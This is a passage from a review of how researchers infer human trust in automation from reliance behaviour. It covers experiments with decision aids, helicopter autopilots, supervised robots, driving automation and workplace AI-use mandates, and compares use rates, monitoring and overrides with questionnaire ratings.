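Gao and Lee plotted simulated operators' use of automation against the difference between trust and self-confidence. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these simulated results, not to people's choices. The curve has the same form as the illustrative rule, with a sensitivity of 5.13 and a shift of −0.09, so a simulated operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal uses automation about 61% of the time. The shift reflects a bias towards automation that Gao and Lee built into the model because the participants in these studies had shown one. In the illustrative rule, c would have to include such a bias, although the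 bias has nothing to do with effort.

### Following advice that is always there

Comparing trust with self-confidence explains reliance less well when people don't have to hand over the task. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to act as quality inspectors and identify faulty products, shown as vertical bars, by their length. Half of the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and each point was a lottery ticket.

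The students first worked alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then practised with an aid that displayed a "sort out" or "pass" cue one second after each picture appeared, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Finally, they made 200 decisions with the aid. Half had a good aid, whose cues were right 90% of the time, and half had a poor one, right 70% of the time. Within each half, 20 students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and 20 did not.

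Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance by sensitivity, or d′, which is 0 for someone who guesses and rises with the ability to tell faulty products from intact ones. Students working alone had an average d′ of 1.79, which corresponds to about 81% correct answers for someone who favours neither answer. The good aid had a d′ of 2.6 and the poor one 1.05. Students should therefore have relied heavily on the good aid and mostly on their own judgement with the poor one.

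Students relied too little on the good aid. After practice, their average trust in it (3.35) was not significantly different from their average self-confidence (3.48), though the aid was clearly better at the task. Without feedback, students with the good aid reached a d′ of 2.0, not significantly higher than working alone. With feedback, they followed the aid more and reached 2.48, still lower than if they had always followed it.

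Feedback led students to follow both aids more closely, but it had no significant effect on their trust ratings. Following them more closely improved performance only with the good aid.

Students with the poor aid followed some of its advice, although they trusted it much less (2.53) than they trusted themselves. Comparing trust with self-confidence would predict that they ignored it. Their d′ of 1.6 was lower than when they worked alone. Across all students, those who trusted the aid more after practice were more likely to follow its "pass" cues later, with a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. Trust did not predict whether they followed "sort out" cues, and self-confidence did not predict whether they followed either type of cue.

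Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that their results don't support the idea that people compare trust with self-confidence. They suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they take some of its advice even when the aid is poor and insist on contributing even when the aid is better than they are. Their experiment did not test this explanation. In the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) attributes the result to individual differences and argues that it shows only that the comparison is an imperfect predictor of reliance.

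Another possible explanation is the design, in which the students never chose between the aid and their own judgement. The cue appeared in every trial and took no effort to read, so they could give it a little weight when a bar was hard to classify and none when it was easy. Someone who is unsure may reasonably consult an aid that is right 70% of the time, though these students used it badly enough to lose accuracy. The idea that people compare trust with self-confidence is more plausible when they have to give up doing the task themselves, as in the pasteurisation plant.

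### Harder tasks

Patton returned to tasks in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the first of three experiments, 150 students matched package barcodes while watching a truck fill up, and dispatched the truck when it was full. An alert that was right in 86% of cases could signal when to dispatch it. After trying the task with and without the alert, the students chose whether to have it for the next block. They made this choice once with easy barcodes and once with difficult ones.

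The difficult barcodes reduced matching accuracy from 93% to 81%, and students rated the workload as higher. But they were no more likely to turn on the alert (60% and 55%, a difference that was not statistically significant). Their confidence that they could dispatch trucks by hand also barely changed, although they dispatched fewer on time (57% instead of 63%). Students who never used the alert trusted it less and were more confident in themselves than those who used it twice.

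The dissertation's other two experiments made the automated task more difficult. Participants had to find the one hostile ship among several on a screen, and an aid could highlight suspects. In the second experiment, which had 50 participants, accuracy was 26% without the aid and 43% with it. People used the aid in 52% of trials with five ships and 63% with twenty. Those who performed worse without the aid were no more likely to use it (the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was 0.007).

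In the third experiment, 86 people faced 2, 15 or 28 ships and rated their trust and self-confidence at each level. The table gives ranges for 15 ships because one group started with 2 and another with 28.

| Ships on screen | 2 | 15 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Turned the aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust rating | 3.20 | 3.21–3.34 | 3.49 |
| Average self-confidence rating | 3.31 | 2.31–2.43 | 2.17 |

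People who went from 2 ships to 15 reported almost the same trust in the aid (3.20 and 3.21) but much less self-confidence, and they used the aid far more. A researcher who equated use with trust would have concluded that trust had risen sharply. The illustrative rule gives this pattern when T stays the same and S falls.

Lower self-confidence only partly explained the increase. In Patton's analysis, self-confidence and the number of ships independently predicted use, while trust stopped predicting it once the number of ships was included. Searching unaided takes more work when there are more ships, so the aid may also have saved more effort. Patton tried to separate real from perceived difficulty by showing people an easier or harder version first, but this did not change how difficult they found 15 ships.

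Overall, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. That difference accounts for about 10% of the variance, far less than the 61% to 87% in Lee's thesis. The two figures measure different things, because Lee modelled how people's use changed from trial to trial and allowed for their individual biases, while Patton's correlations reflect all the differences between people who faced the same choice. Patton also asked about trust after the choice, so some people may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

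### Leaving a good aid unused

An operator may leave an aid off because using it is not worth the trouble. Kirlik (1991) argues this in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, using a helicopter simulation. One person had to fly a scout helicopter and type commands to four others. An autopilot could fly the scout, but it used more fuel and could reach no more than 75% of the top manual speed. The designers expected people to engage the autopilot whenever they had to type and to fly by hand otherwise.

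None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two used the autopilot nearly all the time and one hardly used it. The other two used it for a substantial part of the time, but were no more likely to use it when typing. Kirlik noticed that people seemed to prefer manual control when they had to navigate precisely, because the map cursor they used to direct the autopilot was too coarse.

The timing helps explain why nobody followed the plan. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and the typing sessions lasted 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was also urgent, since a delayed command could lose a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

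Kirlik worked out the best strategy with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a person moves between states, such as "flying by hand with a message to type", and chooses an action in each. Suppose the autopilot earns 1 point per second, and skilled manual flying earns 1.4 but nothing while the pilot is typing. The pilot types for 10 seconds after every 40 seconds without typing.

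- Always flying by hand earns 1.4 × 40 = 56 points every 50 seconds, or 1.12 per second.
- Always using the autopilot earns 1 point per second.
- Engaging the autopilot for each typing session earns 10 points more than flying by hand, or 66, but adds the time needed to engage it and a second to disengage it. If engaging takes 1 second, the pilot earns 66 points in 52 seconds, or 1.27 per second. If it takes 8 seconds, which was roughly the average in the simulation, the pilot earns 66 points in 59 seconds, or 1.12 per second.

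If engaging the autopilot takes 8 seconds, the designers' plan is no better than ignoring the autopilot, even if there is no penalty for delaying a command. When Kirlik set the penalty for each second of delay at five times what the autopilot earned in a second, the plan was best only if engaging took a second or less. Otherwise the best strategy was to use the autopilot all the time or never, depending on how well the person could fly.

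No quantity in this model represents trust. Even a pilot who knew the autopilot would never fail could have good reason to leave it off. More generally, according to the abstract of the 1993 article of the same title, the burden of programming, engaging and disengaging an aid can outweigh its benefits.

Kirlik's argument shows that leaving the autopilot off can be sensible, but not that these pilots did so for that reason. There were only five pilots, and Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely. The model also gives the best strategy for someone fully adapted to the task, and the pilots may not have found it. Even so, in the situation the model describes, a low use rate would be poor evidence of distrust.

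### Isolating trust from the other reasons

Before treating a change in use as a change in trust, a researcher has to check whether self-confidence, effort and stakes changed too. Self-confidence is particularly hard to hold constant because the automation's failures can raise it. In the data that Gao and Lee modelled, people's self-confidence increased significantly when they took manual control during automation faults. An operator who takes the joystick after the aid loses a target may keep tracking by hand because they trust the aid less, or because they found manual tracking easier than expected.

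Researchers cannot infer self-confidence from a test of manual skill. In Patton's barcode experiment, students performed worse without becoming much less confident, and in the first ship experiment, unaided accuracy did not predict who would use the aid. Researchers therefore need people to rate their self-confidence and their trust at the same time and for the same task, preferably before they choose whether to use the automation. Alternatively, researchers can have people choose between betting on the automation and betting on a coin toss, so that their own skill does not matter.

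Effort is easier to control. In the tracking task, the button and the joystick should take equally long to engage, and the warning display should be equally busy in the conditions being compared. The penalty for losing a target should be the same whether the aid or the operator loses it. A researcher who cannot equalise these factors can at least record them to show whether they would raise or lower use. People will use an aid that takes eight seconds to start less often than one that takes one second, even if they trust both equally.

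Comparing one person with another is even harder, because people differ in their biases and in how sharply they respond to the same value of T − S − c. When that value is 0.05, someone with a sensitivity of 10 uses the aid 62% of the time and someone with a sensitivity of 40 uses it 88% of the time, though they trust it equally. Comparing the same person's choices before and after the aid fails removes these differences, as long as they are stable.

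## How well the choice to rely agrees with reported trust

The most direct way to check whether the choice to rely measures trust is to compare it with how much people say they trust the automation. If it measures trust well, people who report more trust should rely more often, and reliance and reported trust should change together. Experiments give little support to the first prediction and mixed support to the second.

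### The average correlation

Patton also reviewed earlier experiments that measured both trust ratings and dependence, meaning either turning the automation on or agreeing with its advice. The review lists 25 correlations between the two, from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of about 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that variation in reported trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, only about 55% of people with above-average trust would also depend on the automation more than average. A journal review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation across people.

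The estimate is rough. Five of the 25 correlations come from one study by Chien and colleagues, which supplies half of the listed participants and probably counts the same people more than once. Weighting each correlation by its listed number of participants gives about 0.16 with that study and 0.10 without it. Selective reporting may also push the average up. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer reported the value of the significant correlation in their quality-inspection task but not of the nonsignificant one.

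Most of the correlations also concern advice that was always on the screen. Only six concern turning automation on or off, and they come from groups of 6, 18 and 23 people. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.04, but they include both the lowest and the highest values in the review. The highest, 0.71, comes from the group of six, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. Patton's own ship experiment, with 86 people, found a correlation of 0.12.

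Use can change with trust even when the two correlate weakly across people. If a better tracking aid raised every operator's trust by 20 points out of 100 and use rate by 10 percentage points, trust and use would rise together even if the most trusting operators never used the aid more than the others did. Patton and Wickens separately analysed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. A researcher who measured only use in such experiments would usually get the direction of the change in trust right but could easily misjudge its size. The factor of two also depends on how one compares a rating scale with a percentage of trials.

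*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports far higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and how often people switched to an AI system's answer. The study pooled all participants' decisions in a task, grouped them by the trust rating the person had last given, and correlated each trust level with the average rate of switching at that level. Averaging removes the effect of nearly everything else that influences a decision. If people used all ratings from 0 to 10 equally often, and the chance of switching rose steadily from 40% at the lowest rating to 60% at the highest, the averages would lie on a straight line, giving a correlation of 1, but the correlation between trust and single decisions would be only 0.13. The high correlations are good evidence that switching becomes more common as trust rises, but they don't show that trust explains much about any one choice.

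### When trust and reliance move together

Some of the better evidence for choice-based measures comes from experiments that try to change trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them detect a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

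Here the explanation changed trust and reliance in the same direction, as one would expect if trust influences reliance. But it could also have affected reliance in another way. For instance, a student who learns why the aid errs may feel better able to spot its errors and so be more willing to use it.

How closely behaviour follows trust also depends on what is at risk. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. Whenever the robot tried to collect an object by itself, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt and collect the object with a joystick. A success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing. To get the most points, a supervisor should have let the robot try if its chance of success seemed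 higher than 4/7, or about 57%. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the path to the object was clear and 75% when there were obstacles.

Mangalindan and colleagues analysed data from 33 supervisors who each completed 71 trials. They fitted a model in which every supervisor is in one of two hidden states, which they call high and low trust, and estimated how likely a supervisor in each state was to rely on the robot. They fitted the model using only the supervisors' behaviour and the events in the task, not the trust ratings.

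| Probability of letting the robot continue | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Obstacles | 0.94 | 0.43 |

By these estimates, an observer learns almost nothing about trust when the path is clear. If the observer starts out thinking that high and low trust are equally likely, seeing the supervisor leave the robot alone on a clear path raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 51%. When there are obstacles, seeing the supervisor leave the robot alone raises it from 50% to 69%, and seeing the supervisor interrupt the robot lowers it from 50% to about 10%.

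The table alone cannot show that the hidden state is trust, because the researchers chose the state to explain interruptions. Any lasting reason to interrupt, such as enjoying the joystick, would have produced a similar pattern. The independent evidence is a question about trust, which supervisors answered on an 11-point scale each time the robot cleared a shelf. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with these ratings, but the estimates varied widely among people who gave middle ratings, and nobody chose the three lowest points. The researchers also had few observations of low trust, so the figure of 0.43 has an error of about 0.15 either way.

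Chancey and Handley argue in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that an aid's errors can affect people's behaviour through trust only if the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the aid involves some risk. These results fit that condition. The supervisors always had a choice, but the robot hardly ever failed on a clear path, so relying on it there involved little risk.

### Refusing an aid for other reasons

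People may also refuse automation they trust because they care about something besides how well it works. In *The Relationship Between Trust and Use Choice in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sanders, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019), participants rated their trust in a robot, chose whether to give a task to the robot or to a human, and explained their choice. Participants who trusted the robot more were more likely to choose it, but the task also mattered a great deal. They chose the robot more often for a task in which someone was likely to die, and gave safety as their main reason. For routine warehouse work they chose the human more often, mainly because they feared that the worker would lose a job and income.

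Wanting to keep a person out of danger and wanting to protect a worker's job are both separate from whether the robot would do the work well. Someone who doubts the robot may still send it into danger because losing a robot is better than losing a life. For warehouse work, confidence in the robot could even make participants less likely to choose it, since a robot that does the job well is a greater threat to the worker. The choice also doesn't depend on participants' self-confidence, because the alternative is another person. It may depend on how much they trust that person, which a rating of the robot doesn't measure.

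Other people refuse automation because they want to do the task themselves. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) describe three errors that lead people to use automation too much or too little. People may not realise that both an automated and a manual option are available, may misjudge how good either option is, or may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Distrust can explain why an operator misjudges an aid, but it is a poor explanation for leaving off an aid the operator knows is better.

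*Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (Beck, McKinney and colleagues, 2009) examined this last case. Operators were told how many errors they and an automated device had made in detecting targets. One group then chose whether to rely on their own performance or on the automation. The other group chose between another person and the automation, so they had less of a personal stake in beating the machine. Beck and colleagues call unwillingness to use automation because of rivalry with it a "John Henry effect", after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

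As predicted, people who could rely on themselves were more likely to reject automation that would have helped them. They were also less likely to use automation that was worse than the alternative. Both results suggest that people generally prefer to do the task themselves, which someone who saw only the use rates could mistake for distrust.

The error counts do not completely rule out a difference in trust. An operator who made more errors than the device may expect to improve with practice or think the device was lucky. But everyone received the same kind of information, so a difference in what they knew about the automation is an unlikely explanation.

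People can also prefer their own judgement to any advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked participants to screen X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they thought was another person. Participants often disregarded both.

### When use changes and trust ratings do not

In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people changed how much they used an aid as its reliability changed, but their average trust rating stayed the same. Participants saw images made up of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They said which colour was more common, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. After practising without the aid, they completed six blocks of 50 trials.

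For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% in the first block to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 40 in each group.

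The switch fraction rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group with the improving aid and fell by about 3 in the group with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.05, against a threshold of 0.01), but the groups' patterns of switching differed significantly (p < 0.001). Their patterns of trust over the blocks did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). Trust also did not differ between the groups overall or change significantly over the blocks. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on a system can change independently of trust in it.

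Another possible explanation is that, as the aid becomes more reliable, participants are wrong in a larger share of the disagreements used to calculate the switch fraction. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time, and the aid's errors are unrelated to the participant's. The participant is then wrong in 30% of their disagreements if the aid is right half the time, and in all of them if the aid is always right. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may switch, say, 60% of the time when they are wrong and 45% when they are right. Their switch fraction would then rise from about 50% to 60% as the aid improved, a gain of 2 points per block, even if their view of the aid did not change.

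These rates are invented, and Holland and colleagues counted switches without regard to whether the first answer was right, so their analysis does not test the idea. If the idea is correct, the switch fraction partly measured the quality of the participants' own judgement. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance. This may also explain the flat trust ratings, because people who cannot tell how well they are doing may not notice that an aid is improving.

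*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a driving-simulator study, reports another mismatch, as its title indicates. A US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found one among pilots. In that study, 17 army aviators managed four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring a system, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Each completed four trials of about five minutes. Automation could take over any of the tasks, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

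The aviators could turn the automation on whenever they liked, which Ranes and colleagues count as delegation. When performance on a task fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested turning the automation on, and accepting the suggestion counted as compliance. The third behavioural measure was how long the automation was engaged. Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system.

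Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust also reported more trust in the system after the trials (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation engaged (p > 0.48 for both), their delegation (p = 0.74 for general trust and 0.99 for trust in the system) or their compliance (p = 0.72 and 0.39). They also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough.

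The type of task mattered much more. The table shows how often the aviators delegated each task, out of 68 trials (17 aviators with four trials each).

| Task | Trials with delegation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 51 | 75% |
| Answering communications | 25 | 37% |
| Monitoring a system | 24 | 35% |

Tracking and resource management need continuous attention, so handing them over probably saves the most effort. Workload was also related to compliance, with an average rating of 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Since prompts appeared when an aviator was doing badly at a task, accepting one may reflect difficulty with the task more than trust in the automation.

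Time in use is also an imperfect measure of voluntary reliance in this experiment. Delegation contributed more to it than compliance did, which Ranes and colleagues attribute to the aviators' sense of control. But an aviator can delegate at the start of a trial, whereas a prompt comes only after performance has dropped, when less time remains. The software could also hand a task to the automation without asking, and any handovers of this kind would have added forced use to the total.

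The main weakness is the small sample of 17 people. Even an observed correlation of zero between general trust and use would rule out only true correlations stronger than about 0.48 in either direction. If the true correlation is 0.15, as in Patton's review, a study this size has about a 9% chance of finding a statistically significant one. An 80% chance would require about 350 people. The four trust ratings per aviator help because they allow comparisons between one aviator's trials, but four ratings from one person carry less information than ratings from four people. The experiment is good evidence that trust did not dominate the aviators' choices, but weak evidence that it had no influence.

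### Why the match is weak

The choice to rely could match reported trust weakly because either the choice or the questionnaire measures trust poorly, or because the two measure different things. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

If the choice to rely is the source of the mismatch, it should agree better with reported trust when a researcher removes other reasons for choosing and puts something at stake. Some evidence supports this. In the maze experiments by Robinette and colleagues, following the robot matched reported trust more closely in the simulated emergency than when people played for a small bonus. The supervisors studied by Mangalindan and colleagues also revealed more about their trust when the robot might fail. A direct test would give the same people both easy and risky choices with the same automation and check whether their trust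 ratings predict the risky choices better.

Questionnaires also have problems, because they can make people give a number to a question they think makes no sense. In *Can you trust your trust measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people mark items of common trust questionnaires as not applicable to a particular robot or to robots in general. People used this option, especially for items about the social side of trust, but offering it made no statistically significant difference to the average scores.

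A questionnaire may also ask about a whole system when trust differs by task. The aviators gave one set of answers per trial about a system that helped with four tasks. An aviator who trusted it to track a target but not to answer communications could not say so, and would have looked inconsistent when delegating one task and keeping the other. If this is the problem, answers to a question about the particular task, asked just before each choice, should predict that choice much better than answers to a general checklist.

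Random error in either measure also weakens the match. A standard formula in the theory of psychological tests relates the correlation that researchers observe to the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the ratings × consistency of the choices)

Consistency here runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). If it is 0.8 for the ratings and 0.5 for the choices, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.24. A true correlation of 0.6 would require both measures to have a consistency of only 0.25, and researchers are unlikely to use measures that noisy. Random error can therefore explain some of the weak match across people, but probably not most of it.

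The remaining explanation is that ratings and choices capture different things. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. If so, some influences should change only choices and others only trust. Two experiments described earlier each show one half of this pattern. Patton's participants used an aid far more when there were more ships to search, but their trust ratings barely changed. The participants of Xie and colleagues reported more trust when they believed that a person was guiding the drone, but did not delegate significantly more often.

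This seems the best supported of the three explanations, since it also accounts for the people who chose a human to protect a job or declined an aid out of rivalry. However, each half of the pattern depends on one measure not changing, which could happen because the measure is insensitive. A stronger test would first check that each measure can detect a change in trust, for instance after the automation fails, and then apply both kinds of influence to the same large group of people.

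## What can be measured when reliance is forced

When use is compulsory, the use rate can still vary, but for reasons unrelated to what operators think of the automation. Suppose an aid automatically hands back control whenever the target moves too fast. If that happens 15% of the time, the use rate is 85%. A software update that lets the aid follow faster targets might raise the rate to 95%, even if operators like the new version less.

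Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, recommend separate measures for the attitude of trust, the intention to rely and reliance itself. When reliance is required, intention and reliance may mostly reflect the requirement, so the attitude is the one still worth measuring.

### Monitoring

Researchers often record monitoring with eye-tracking glasses and calculate the share of time a person spends looking at the automated task. Frequent glances suggest low trust, since operators in Lee's pasteurisation experiments monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

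The evidence from driving is mixed. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they checked on the automation. But Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, cite several studies that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others that did not.

People may watch an automated aid closely, or look away from it, for reasons other than trust. A tired operator may stop watching an aid they distrust, and an operator who finds the aid interesting may watch it closely while trusting it completely. A second task, in which the operator responds to warnings on another display, can help to identify tiredness. Tiredness should slow these responses, while trust should speed them up because it frees attention for the warnings. Interest is harder to rule out. A distrustful operator should look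 most when the aid is likely to fail, such as when the target speeds up in a tracking task, but a fast target may also be more interesting to watch.

The stakes affect monitoring too. Suppose a glance takes attention worth 2 points and always catches a failure in time. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of failure multiplied by the loss is more than 2. An operator who expects the aid to fail 1% of the time should check if the penalty for a lost target is 500 points (0.01 × 500 = 5), but one who expects it to fail 10% of the time should not check if the penalty is 10 points (0.1 × 10 = 1). The operator with more trust looks more often, so gaze can be used to compare trust only between people who stand to lose the same amount.

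### Overrides, response time and checking

Software can log every occasion on which a person takes back control or changes the automation's decision, but the number of overrides alone is an ambiguous measure of trust. Two operators might each override a tracking aid six times in an hour, one only after it has lost the target and the other only while it is tracking well. The first may trust the aid the rest of the time, whereas the second probably doubts it. As with switches between manual and automatic control, researchers need to know what happened just before each override, and also how many failures the operator let pass.

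Response time runs from the start of a failure to the person's first corrective action. Walker and colleagues note that a slow response can often be interpreted as overtrust (more trust than the system deserves). But a four-second response might include two seconds to notice the failure, one to decide what to do and one to reach the controls, and trust has little effect on the time taken to reach them. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator study, drivers watching videos had to pause them by hand before or after reacting to a problem, and the researchers saw this complicate the response. A driver could therefore have looked complacent because the tablet was awkward to use. Response time can also be measured only when the system fails, and seeing a failure is likely to change the person's trust.

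When an aid produces text, code or recommendations, software can record whether people check the result by opening the source document, editing the draft or running a test. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now* describes a company whose employees saved 11 hours a week by using AI but spent 6.4 hours on "botsitting", which included supplying data, correcting outputs and fixing bugs. Those hours are a poor measure of distrust, because supplying data is part of using the tool and the time people spend on corrections depends on how many errors the tool makes. If an employer requires staff to check every output, a log of their checks mainly measures compliance with the rule.

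Researchers can also ask people directly how much they trust the automation, though compulsion can make the answers less frank. In a survey by JobAssist, described in TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, 34% of workers said they had avoided giving negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its use. Anonymous surveys run by someone other than the employer should reduce this problem.

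### Three driving experiments

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals them to.

Ebinger and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car on a 33-kilometre stretch of highway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They could also switch off the automation whenever they thought it necessary, so their reliance was not fully forced, and each takeover was an override. Everyone first completed a low-risk drive in sunshine, then a high-risk drive with heavy rain and four slight swerves towards the lane marking. The researchers also told them that half their pay depended on how well the high-risk drive went, though everyone received the full amount. The drivers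 rated over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7, eight times in each drive.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the videos | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed as they would if risk lowered trust and lower trust reduced reliance. But rain and swerves also give drivers a reason to watch the road even if they trust the car, and the threat to their pay gives them a reason to step in. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because the high-risk drive combined them.

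The high-risk drive also always followed the low-risk one. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their hypotheses, since trust and reliance tend to grow with use. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not help distinguish lower trust from greater caution.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Reported trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the early-failure group, drivers watched the road more after the car failed but soon went back to their videos, while their reported trust took longer to recover. Gaze data alone would therefore have suggested that trust returned sooner than the drivers said it had. Ebinger and colleagues could not tell whether trust and monitoring recover at different speeds,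 because they averaged gaze over one-minute periods but asked about trust at particular moments.

Petkac and colleagues used drivers' hand position on the steering wheel as a different sign of trust. They analysed videos of 25 drivers in a simulator that behaved the same way for everyone. The researchers had told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake and to watch the road, as at Level 2. They had told the other that the car would handle everything but that they should be ready to take over on request, as at Level 3. Each driver went through eight near-collisions with a car driven by an experimenter. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top), and treated a higher score as a sign of lower trust.

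The Level 2 group held their hands higher, with an average score of 3.60 against 2.45, but the groups did not differ significantly on two trust questionnaires. Petkac and colleagues suggest that behaviour may reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 drivers kept their hands on the wheel because the researchers had told them to. Such an order affects hand position just as an order to use an aid affects the use rate. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have led to compliance, although they say this about the Level 3 group. The study had only 25 drivers, so the questionnaires could also have missed a real difference.

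Hand position was mostly unrelated to the questionnaire answers within each group too. The one significant correlation went in the wrong direction, with Level 3 drivers who reported more distrust holding their hands lower (r = −0.65). This may be due to chance, because the researchers tested several correlations. Comparing each driver with their own starting position would remove the effect of the instructions. Drivers in both groups raised their hands only slightly as the collision alert approached, and they may just have been getting ready to steer.

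A third approach, the "trust fall", tests whether drivers intervene at a critical moment. It is named after the team-building exercise in which people fall backwards and count on colleagues to catch them. Drivers first learn what a simulated car can do by riding through situations such as a road without lane markings or a red traffic light. Another car then cuts in sharply ahead. The automation will avoid a collision, but the drivers do not know this and must decide at once whether to take over. Leaving the car in control counts as a sign of high trust.

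In the first trial of this method, 30 of 42 drivers (71%) took evasive action. Some may have braked by reflex because they thought they were about to crash, so this figure is not the share of drivers who distrusted the car. The test was designed to capture reactions that people have no time to reason about, so it is better evidence of how drivers act under threat than of their considered opinion. Drivers of a more capable version of the car did not report significantly more trust than drivers of a less capable one. Many drivers had also taken over in earlier situations that the car would have handled, which made it harder for them to learn what it could do.

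### Required AI use at work

In a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies, cited in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026), 58% required at least some of their employees to use artificial intelligence.

Several large employers also began to track AI use or tie it to careers. *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Financial Times report, reports that the consulting firm Accenture started recording senior employees' weekly logins to AI tools in February 2026 and told them that use would count in promotion decisions. It also reports that the payments company Block required daily use of generative AI, that the accounting firm KPMG planned to grade AI use in its 2026 performance reviews, and that Amazon set a target of 80% weekly use for its internal AI coding tools. Meta told IT Brew that it bases reviews on the impact of AI tools,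 not on how much employees use them. Remote, which sells software for managing staff, required its roughly 2,000 employees to take a five-hour AI course (Sukheja, *AI will run the world*). A compulsory course is weaker evidence than a login target of how much employees must use AI afterwards.

Later in the year, some employers tried to limit AI use. Amazon warned its engineers against "tokenmaxxing", which *Beyond tokenmaxxing* (Kumari, 2026) describes as using as many tokens as possible to appear more productive. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. An engineer's token count could therefore rise under a target and fall under a spending cap without any change in the engineer's trust.

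Company records can also miss AI use, because staff may use unauthorised tools instead of the approved ones. People Matters' *3 in 10 employees admit sabotaging AI adoption at work* reports that the research firm Gartner lists this practice among forms of resistance. Employees who do this may rely on AI heavily but hardly appear in their employer's logs.

Surveys of employees often measure something other than trust in the tool. Jordamøn cites a ManpowerGroup survey of nearly 14,000 workers. Regular AI use rose by 13% in 2025, to 45% of workers, while confidence in using the technology fell by 18%. The article treats the drop in confidence as a fall in trust, but confidence in using a tool is closer to self-confidence. ITPro reports a survey of 112,000 workers by the company Culture Amp, in which eight in ten trusted their employer to use AI responsibly, though employees who trust their employer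 can still doubt the tool.

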